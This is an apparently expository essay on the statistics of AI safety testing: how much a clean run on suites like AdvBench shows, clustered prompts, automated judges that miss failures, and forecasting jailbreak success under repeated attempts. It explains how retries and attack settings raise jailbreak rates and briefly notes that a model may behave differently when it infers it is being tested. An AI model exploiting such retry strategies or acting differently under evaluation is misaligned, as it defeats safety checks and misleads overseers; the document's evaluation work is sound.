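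Kaur also calculates that, at the lower pair of rates, a single failure among the 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54, so it is stronger evidence than a clean result. At the higher pair, the clean result is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the unsafe rate is about one in 750, or roughly 0.69/*n* for *n* prompts. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss benchmarks altogether, since a clean result is more informative than a failure when the harm is common.

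This comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because Kaur measures the size of each shift and ignores its direction. If an unsafe system fails on one prompt in 100, it should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and an acceptable system should produce between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either, so it lowers the odds that the system is unsafe, by a factor of 6.8. No failures would lower them by a factor of 13.7. Both results lower the odds whenever the unsafe rate is above about one in 375, and in that range Kaur's claim means only that no failures are better than one.

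A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the system can produce the harmful output, which these ratios do not establish. Kaur notes that a clean result is hardly evidence against this if the harm is rare, whereas a reproduced failure is nearly decisive if false alarms are rare.

How low the ratio needs to be depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. The developer minimizes the expected cost by releasing only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/*L*, so the test has to achieve a likelihood ratio of at most

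1/(*L* × prior odds)

If a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe before testing, and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for the ratio is 0.01. Kaur calculates that reaching it takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is one in 100, and 9,204 if it is one in 1,000. AdvBench is too small for either. But a developer with good reason to put the odds at ten to one that the system is safe needs a ratio of only 0.1, which takes 458 prompts if the unsafe rate is one in 100. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about releasing the model after the same clean run of AdvBench.

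### Measuring a test's power with a positive control

The ratio depends on the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀, which both depend on the attack, the judge and the rest of the procedure as well as the system. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, treating each whole attack campaign as one trial. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That single result is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

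Now suppose that the campaign breaks 90% of acceptable systems too. It will fail against one system in ten of either kind, so the ratio is 0.1/0.1, which is 1. A clean result is then due to chance and provides no evidence about whether the system is acceptable. If the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable systems, five clean runs still provide slightly less evidence than one clean run of the campaign that breaks only 10% of them. A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough to make a clean result strong evidence.

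Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, ask whether a long series of successful tests means that a program has few faults or that the tests are ineffective. The answer depends on what they call testability, which is how likely a faulty program is to fail when tested. They add that high testability isn't always desirable, because in a program too complex to be free of faults, it can mean that the remaining faults cause failures more often in use. Developers therefore want to expose faults through better tests rather than through a system that fails more readily.

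To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a system they already know is unsafe. They run the full procedure against it many times, each time from scratch, and count how often they detect the problem. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish the detection rate, and argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without it.

The control needs enough runs to estimate the detection rate, *q*₁, precisely. Suppose testers detect the problem in 18 of 20 control runs, and the procedure also finds a failure in 10% of acceptable systems. If *q*₁ is 90%, one clean run on the real system divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. But the exact one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for 18 out of 20 is about 72%, and if *q*₁ is that low, a clean run divides the odds by only about three.

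The control also has to resemble the danger the developer fears. A chatbot with all its safeguards removed would be easy to catch, so catching it every time wouldn't show that the test can find one obscure gap in a well-protected system. Kaur warns that a model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. The detection rate from the control would then overstate the test's power against the real system.

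Estimating *q*₀ is even harder because it requires systems that everyone agrees are acceptable. When testers can find only an upper bound, Kaur recommends using that bound as a cautious choice, since it understates the evidence.

### Telling a rate from half that rate

Kaur's most sweeping claim is an impossibility theorem. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials and the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000, even a clean run of all 100,000 can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The theorem applies only to harms below that rate, and nobody has measured how rare most catastrophic harms are. A stricter judge that counts more responses as failures can also raise a harm's rate above the limit.

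The mathematics is sound, but it concerns distinguishing a failure rate from one half as large, which is harder than putting an upper bound on it. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has less than a 5% chance of passing 2,995 in a row. Reducing the odds that the failure rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by the corresponding factor of 20 takes 5,987 clean trials, about twice as many. More trials are needed because the better system would often fail the test too. With a failure rate of one in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 trials.

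The table below uses Kaur's formula to compare different acceptable rates with a fixed unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

| Acceptable rate | Factor by which 3,000 clean trials lower the odds of unsafe | Clean trials needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9 in 10,000 | 1.4 | about 23,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 (Kaur's choice) | 4.5 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.9 | 2,558 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19.5 | 2,325 |
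| Zero | 20.1 | 2,302 |

The same 3,000 passes can look like weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on which systems the developer would be willing to release. Half the unsafe failure rate is a natural benchmark for a company that claims to have halved its failures. It seldom suits a release decision, because half of an unacceptable rate may still be unacceptable.

However, a more generous comparison doesn't help small suites much. Even if "acceptable" means that the system never fails, the limit for 100,000 trials moves only from one in 72,000 to one in 144,000. The number of trials needed still grows in proportion to the harm's rarity, so Kaur's conclusion about very rare harms holds to within a factor of two.

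The argument that a clean result can outweigh a failure is much more sensitive to the choice of acceptable rate. If the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the unsafe rate instead of half, the unsafe rate above which a clean result on 520 prompts outweighs a single failure rises from one in 750 to one in 224. At an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, a single failure then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by about 60, compared with 1.54 in Kaur's comparison. A clean result lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.7. A developer who would accept only very rare failures should therefore treat even one as serious evidence against the system.

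## When tests resemble each other and judges miss failures

The calculations so far assume that the chatbot's 3,000 prompts are independent trials and that the judge recognises every failure. Adversarial suites often break both assumptions, and breaking either one can make a clean result much weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests.

### Prompts built from shared templates

As Kaur notes, testers usually produce thousands of attack prompts by paraphrasing a modest number of templates. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize AdvBench for its short, highly repetitive prompts.

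Suppose the chatbot's developer wrote 60 templates and made 50 variants of each. In the extreme case, the chatbot either refuses all 50 variants of a template or fails on all 50. The result on one variant then determines the results on the other 49, so the suite has only 60 independent trials. The upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, instead of 0.1%. At 10 million requests a day, the bound rises from about 10,000 failures to about 487,000.

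Most suites fall between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians measure the dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same cluster (here, two variants of one template). It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second variant fails if the first one did.

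If each of *n* outcomes has variance σ² and they are independent, their average has variance σ²/*n*. In clusters of *m*, each outcome is also correlated with *m* − 1 others, and the variance of the average grows to

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally well. With 50 variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the chatbot's 3,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 508.

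Adding variants of a template soon stops helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of the ratings needed to compare language models, uses the same formula and shows that the data needed grow without limit as the target approaches 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.1, one template can never be worth more than 10 independent trials, however many variants it has. The developer's 60 templates can't be worth more than 600 independent trials, and the developer can exceed that limit only by writing new templates.

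### A better bound for clustered tests

The design effect describes the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula for zero failures is only an approximation. The alternative is a beta-binomial model. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean *p*, and the template's variants then fail independently at that rate. The distribution's two parameters are

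*a* = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ

and the chance that all *m* variants of a template pass is

[*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)]

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every pass makes it more likely that the chatbot handles this template well. Raising the product to the 60th power gives the chance of a clean result on the whole suite, and the upper bound is the *p* that makes this chance 5%.

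| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 508 | 0.59% | 0.29% |
| 0.25 | 13.25 | 226 | 1.3% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 118 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

In this example, the approximation is conservative by a factor of about two for the middle values of ρ. But even the beta-binomial bound nearly triples at a correlation of only 0.1.

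A clean run can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ, because all 3,000 outcomes are the same and there is no variation to divide between templates. The developer has to estimate ρ from an earlier model that failed more often or from a positive control, or else assume a cautious value.

The correlation between responses to the same prompt can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, measured it at 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, the study's 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study didn't test safety, so its figure shouldn't be applied to refusals, but it suggests that correlations well above 0.1 are plausible.

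In ordinary evaluations, an adjusted standard error can correct for clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for cases such as one question translated into many languages. When no trial fails, though, the adjusted standard error is zero, as is the textbook margin. Even when some trials fail, intervals can be unreliable in small evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated clustered questions, and only those from a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

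### Claude 2 and the choice of trial

Responses sampled from the same prompt also form a cluster. Claude 2 produced harmful results on four of 328 prompts, which gave an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses, while the count of four refers to prompts.

A claim about deployment concerns the failure rate per response, because responses are what users receive, and the model card doesn't contain enough information to calculate that rate. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses and the other 324 produced none, the rate in the test was from 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, the attack in one of the flagged cases worked in about half of the sampled responses. If all four prompts behaved like that, ρ would be about 0.5 and the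 1,640 responses would be equivalent to about 547 independent ones.

The same question would have arisen if there had been no failures. Zero failures in 1,640 independent responses gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate. If the five responses to each prompt always agree, the bound is 0.91%. Kaur asks developers to publish the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, and either ρ or the effective sample size, and says that almost none do.

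### A small doubt about independence

A developer can see which prompts share a template, but other reasons for dependence may be invisible. Salako and Zhao ask what happens if an assessor is fairly sure, but not certain, that trials are independent.

They use a Markov model, in which the outcome of each trial depends only on the outcome before it. The model has two parameters: *x*, the probability that any one trial fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of *n* clean trials is

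(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. At λ = 1, every trial repeats the outcome of the first, so the chance of a clean result is 1 − *x* no matter how long the test is.

Salako and Zhao take their example's target, at most one failure in 10,000 demands, from the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. They consider three assessors whose priors all have a mean failure rate of one in 10,000. Before testing, the three are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between successive trials and 5% to negative correlation. They then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence in the target consistent with these beliefs after *n* trials without a failure.

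At first, the conservative confidence almost matches the confidence calculated assuming independence. As clean trials accumulate, the conservative confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, while the other approaches certainty. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall happens whenever the probability of positive correlation is above zero. Doubt about negative correlation makes no visible difference.

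It seems absurd that passing more tests could count against a system, so a simplified version with invented numbers may help. Suppose an assessor considers only three possibilities:

- a 60% chance that the system is good, failing independently once in 20,000 trials;
- a 35% chance that it is bad, failing independently once in 2,000;
- a 5% chance that it is equally bad but every trial repeats the outcome of the first.

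| Clean trials | Probability that the system is good |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 3,000 | 80% |
| 8,000 | 88% |
| 30,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 7% |

Passing the early trials mostly rules out the bad system with independent failures, so confidence rises. That leaves the good system and the bad one whose trials all give the same result. The good system isn't perfect and would probably have failed by the 100,000th trial, while the repeating system passes any number of trials with probability 0.9995. An extremely long clean run is therefore easier to explain by a flaw in the test than by a very good system.

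The fall to zero depends on several assumptions, including that the assessor gives no probability to a system that never fails. If 10 of the 60 percentage points assigned to the good system went to a perfect one instead, the confidence would settle at about 67%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this, in which the two calculations agree much better when the prior allows for a perfect system.

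The worst case also attaches all of the positive correlation to bad systems. An assessor who split that 5% equally between good and bad systems would end up about 50% confident. The worst case must also allow perfect correlation. If every bad system had some fixed chance of failing after a success, a long enough test would expose it, and under priors like those in the paper, confidence would recover. The theorem also requires the assessor's initial confidence in the target to be between 5% and 95%, inclusive, so that both doubts fit.

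The Markov model doesn't naturally describe the chatbot's suite, because it links each trial to the next, whereas the developer's prompts are correlated through their templates, whatever order they run in. It also can't represent a change in the failure rate after an update. But Salako and Zhao suggest that successes may cluster because the tests are too easy or because the judge doesn't recognise the failures. Both reasons apply to chatbots too, and running more trials of the same kind fixes neither problem.

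### Failures that the judge doesn't detect

A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of actual failures that it detects. If a trial fails with probability *p*, the judge records a failure with probability *ps*. Solving (1 − *ps*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))/*s* ≈ 3/(*ns*)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 raises the bound for the chatbot's 3,000 clean trials from 0.100% to 0.125%, or about 12,500 failures a day. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the bound is 0.33%, or about 33,000 failures a day. The developer would then need almost 10,000 clean trials to bring the bound back to 0.100%. If the sensitivity is zero, the test gives no bound.

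Both values are realistic. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, which two older Llama models had produced under one automated attack. The first author labelled all the responses by hand and found 48 successful attacks. For four of the judges, the table shows how many of the 48 each missed, and the bound that 3,000 clean trials would give if the judge's sensitivity were the same in the chatbot's test.

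| Judge | Missed, out of 48 | Sensitivity | Bound after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.11% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 85% | 0.12% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 56% | 0.18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 27% | 0.37% |

These sensitivities are rough, since they rest on 48 cases and one person's labels. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point. Some of the disagreement with them comes from different definitions of harm. The HarmBench classifier checks whether a response is a clear instance of what the attacker requested. The human labeler required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons or hacking counted any response that gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work.

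A judge's average sensitivity can also hide the fact that it misses one type of harm entirely. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. If the chatbot's developer used such a judge, a clean result would provide hardly any evidence that the chatbot avoids misinformation, however well the judge detected other harms.

A judge's blind spots matter even more when prompts come in clusters. Suppose the 50 prompts from each of the chatbot's 60 templates all pass or all fail together, and the judge detects 30% of failures. If the judge misses each failure independently, it will almost certainly catch at least one of the 50 from a broken template, and the bound stays at 4.9%. If it misses either all 50 or none, the bound rises to about 16%.

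### What the audit of model judges found

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, checked model judges against 6,642 human-verified labels. It covers 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, four open-weight models and five ways of prompting or attacking them. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled only those that it scored as harmful. They agreed with it on just 1,437, or 22%. (The paper gives these counts but attaches the two percentages the wrong way round.)

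Four other judges then scored a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on unaltered requests was as low as 45% for one model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold didn't help much, because the scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

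The audit is strong evidence that judges raise false alarms, and that published attack success rates can be too high as a result. It is weaker evidence about clean results, because people never looked at the responses that StrongREJECT passed and so couldn't count the failures it missed. The labelled sample also consists of responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which are harder to judge than the mostly plain refusals in an ordinary test.

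A judge that is too strict makes a clean result harder to get, but a developer who gets one still has at least as much evidence as the bound implies.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope because their mistakes overlap. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. For three of the judges, when all the others misclassified a response, that judge was right only about 17% to 30% of the time, far below its overall accuracy. Multiplying the judges' individual miss rates, as though their mistakes were independent, would therefore make a panel look much more reliable than it is.

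### When two success rates measure the same thing

Developers often cite a clean result alongside a comparison, such as a lower attack success rate than the previous model's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that are together sufficient for such comparisons to be meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its quantity accurately.

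The first condition failed in one published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher figure in effect counted a jailbreak as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the lower figure was based on a single response. One method may still be more effective than the other, but these figures aren't enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

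For the second condition, they write the expected success rate that a judge reports as

sensitivity × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate. They give an example in which two systems both have an α of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of failures on one system and 76% on the other, with false-alarm rates of 30% and 16%. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If both systems passed 3,000 trials without a recorded failure, the same judge would give them different upper bounds, 0.11% and 0.13%.

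The problem occurs with real judges. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, human labels gave the two Llama models similar success rates, 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5% and 7.7%, while the HarmBench classifier reversed the order with 4.4% and 1.9%. The HarmBench gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper that used only one of these judges could easily have named the wrong model as safer.

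Some prompts can't produce a real failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published suite. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A pass on a harmless prompt adds to the number of trials but doesn't show how the system handles harmful requests.

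### How many passes to check by hand

The obvious remedy is for people to read some of the responses the judge passed. Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement says that staff regularly checked by hand the results of the company's automated red-team test.

Checking a random sample of passes gives only limited assurance that the judge missed no failures. If the chatbot's developer reads 300 of the 3,000 passes and finds no failures, the judge could still have missed as many as 28 in the whole suite, at 95% confidence. Taken alone, the 300 checks amount to a 300-trial test with a human judge, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Someone would have to read nearly all 3,000 responses to support the original bound of 0.1% without relying on the automated judge.

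Measuring the judge's sensitivity on known failures, from a positive control or from earlier models, takes much less work. If the judge catches all of 14 known failures, its sensitivity is at least 80% with 95% confidence. Showing at least 90% takes 29 failures with no misses, and showing at least 95% takes 59. These numbers follow from the same formula as the bound for zero failures, because a judge with sensitivity *s* catches *k* independent failures in a row with probability *s*ᵏ. If the judge misses some, the exact lower limit can still be calculated. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of 48, which supports a sensitivity of at least 85%.

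The developer can then divide the original bound by the lower limit for *s*. With 29 catches out of 29, the chatbot's bound becomes about 0.11%. Each limit has a 5% chance of error, so the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence. To keep it at 95%, the developer can calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence.

The known failures used to measure a judge's sensitivity have to resemble those it might miss in the real test. Fifty variants of one harmful answer still form a single cluster. A judge that handles an old model's answers well may also do worse on a new model's, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found when it compared models. So a developer should collect failures across the harms and attacks in the suite, and calculate sensitivity separately for any harm that matters on its own.

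The remaining effort is well spent on responses where the judges disagree. All eight judges tested by Wan and colleagues agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were not successful attacks and that 10 were. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 actual successes. At most three successes can have been among the 918, because Llama Guard 3, one of the eight judges, missed only three in total. Someone who read only the 112 disputed responses and the 10 that every judge accepted would therefore have found at least 45 of the 48. A random sample of the responses that every judge rejected is still necessary, because only this check can reveal successful attacks that all the judges miss.

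Human checkers make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could judge whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. They recommend reporting the annotators' relevant expertise with the results. For a suite about hacking or biology, a developer may therefore need specialists to read even a few dozen responses.

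## When attackers can try many times

A user who keeps sending the chatbot a request it refuses may eventually get a harmful answer by chance. The simplest case is a user who learns nothing from the refusals. Attackers who do learn from them need a separate analysis.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is one minus the chance of a clean result:

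1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in 10,000, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, a 63% chance in 10,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 29,956 attempts. A developer also needs 29,956 trials without a failure to rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence, because both figures come from the same equation.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary safety benchmarks by sending identical prompts many times. Models that scored similarly after a few responses per prompt could fail at substantially different rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater treats the responses as independent trials but warns that shared conditions on the provider's servers could correlate them.

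### Why one average rate misleads

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard to get past the safeguards. Suppose two chatbots both fail on one trial in 1,000 on average. The first has a one in 1,000 chance of failing each time it gets a request, whatever the request is. The second always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others. Both have a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-prompt suite. But if attackers try each request 1,000 times, they succeed on 63% of requests with the first chatbot and only 0.1% with the second.

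Real systems fall somewhere in between. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 as a coding assistant, 9.26% of attack attempts succeeded, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In nine of the scenarios, every attempt failed. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, the chance of that happening in any given one would have been less than one in 200 million.

An attack's success also depends on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 settings of one attack on 100 harmful requests to an open model. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests, about five times the average, and at least one setting worked on each request. An attacker can try every setting on such a list without learning from earlier attempts.

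Even so, a suite with one attempt per prompt does limit what retries can achieve. For a given average failure rate, *N* attempts break the most requests when all requests are equally hard, because further attempts at a request that has already been broken are wasted. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of requests that *N* independent attempts would break is therefore

1 − 0.05^(*N*/*n*)

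After the chatbot's 3,000 clean trials, an attacker's chance of at least one success could still be as high as 1% with 10 attempts, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The clean result therefore gives almost no assurance against someone willing to try 3,000 times.

The developer could instead use the 3,000 trials to test 30 randomly chosen requests 100 times each. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the share of requests that break within 100 attempts is again 9.5%. This design covers far fewer requests, but it measures the effect of retries directly and doesn't assume that attempts at the same request are independent.

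### A mixture of easy and hard requests

To predict results between these extremes, a developer needs to know how difficulty varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own success rate per attempt, θ, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β.

The chance that all *N* attempts at a request fail is then the same beta-binomial product as for clustered prompts, with repeated attempts at a request in place of variants of a template. The factor for the attempt that follows *j* failures is (β + *j*)/(α + β + *j*), which equals 1 − α/(α + β + *j*), and for large *j* its logarithm is about −α/*j*. Adding up 1/*j* as far as *N* gives roughly ln *N*, so the whole product shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). The share of requests that an attacker breaks within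 *N* attempts is then approximately

1 − *C* × *N*^(−α), where *C* = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. These values make *C* about 1.69 and the average success rate 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The table compares the exact mixture with a system where every request has that average rate.

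| Attempts per request | Broken if all requests are equally hard | Broken under the mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89.4% |

The approximation gives 73.2% for 100 attempts and 89.3% for 1,000, but it is useless for a single attempt, where it gives a negative number.

Under the mixture, the first attempt at a request has a 9.1% chance of success. If 100 attempts have failed, the next has a chance of only 0.4%, because the requests that remain unbroken are mostly the hard ones. The parameter α sets how quickly the attacker makes progress. Halving the share of unbroken requests takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is about 6 times as many if α is 0.4 and 76 times as many if it is 0.16. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as making risk grow quickly, which contradicts their own formula.)

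*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, over repeated attempts at a set of problems, the gap between the overall success rate and 100% shrinks as a power of the number of attempts if and only if the distribution of the problems' single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. A forecast for many attempts therefore depends on the requests that almost never succeed on a single attempt, and a short test reveals least about those.

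### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 independent attempts at every request. They then drew 100 attempts per request from this pool, fitted α, and predicted how many requests would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts.

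The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the basic formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because if all 100 attempts at a request fail, the observed rate is zero, and the method predicts that no further attempt will succeed.

Nine of the mixture's 12 predictions were too low, making the system look safer than it was. The worst put the share of broken requests at 82.5% when it was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed the researchers' goodness-of-fit check in only nine of the 12 cases, although the forecasts remained fairly accurate in the other three.

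The ranking of attacks depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted mixtures imply that the ADV-LLM attack succeeds on 27% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 15% for the Text Augmentation attack. By 15 attempts, Text Augmentation was ahead, and after 1,000 it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who chooses attacks for a test suite by their success on one attempt may therefore leave out the one that a persistent user would prefer.

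The same model can be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case, Feng and colleagues used the results of 200 attempts per request to predict that breaking 95% of the requests would take 466 attempts per request. It took 484.

Extending such forecasts much further is riskier. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench prompts on small open models. The exponent, which the Beta mixture assumes settles at α, kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Forecasts fitted to the first 100 attempts missed the share of unbroken prompts by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on another. Biroli's alternative, in which difficulty follows a different distribution, missed by a factor of about 1.2 on both. If the exponent does keep rising, a forecast with a fixed exponent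 will overestimate how many requests stay unbroken, which may help explain why Feng's predictions tended to be low.

Repeated attempts also multiply a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts per request it will have flagged at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never fails. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that sending unchanged requests many times appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a model judge, and 42% in an informal manual review. Biroli had people check a sample of responses and found that only 14% of one judge's positive verdicts on one model were correct, so the fitted curves don't measure rates of real harm.

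### When no attempt succeeds

The Beta mixture cannot be usefully fitted when no attack succeeded. Fitting chooses the α and β that make the observed results most probable. With no successes, those results are most probable if the success rate is zero on every request, so the fit pushes α towards zero or β towards infinity. The forecast is then 0% for any number of attempts, even though the data are also consistent with much higher success rates.

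Suppose the chatbot's average failure rate is one in 10,000, so it has a 74% chance of passing its suite. If α is 1 and β is 9,999, attackers who make 10,000 attempts at each request will break half of the requests. If α is 0.01 and β is 99.99, they will break only 4.5%. Both mixtures have the same average, and a suite that tries each prompt once can't distinguish them, even if some trials fail.

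Testers can estimate the spread only if they make repeated attempts at many requests and some of those attempts succeed. In a simulation with a budget of 10,000 trials, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α by making about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. A developer whose current model never fails could fit the mixture to an older model, but would have to assume that difficulty varies in the same way on both.

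Some requests may be unbreakable, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues allow for this with an extra parameter, the share of requests whose success rate is exactly zero, so the attack success rate levels off below 100%. But 100 failed attempts can't distinguish a request that can never succeed from one that succeeds once in a million attempts. Under stricter judging, as many as 43 of Biroli's 400 prompts never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. Biroli's method assumes only that the difficulty of these prompts exceeds some level, because the attempts can't show by how much.

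### Forecasts from output probabilities

A refusal doesn't show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer. The developer can often find this out, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular response gives the exact chance of that response, even if it never appears in a sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures among far more queries than they test. They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it to a score:

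ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose the chatbot's developer measures 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. These represent the worst query in 1,000 and the worst in 100, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst in a day's 10 million about 1.3%. The developer could thus use a test with no harmful responses to predict a query that produces one about once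 in 80 attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻⁷, the same calculation would give a probability of one in 13,000 for the worst query of the day. A line fitted to ten points would vary less than this one, which is fitted to two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

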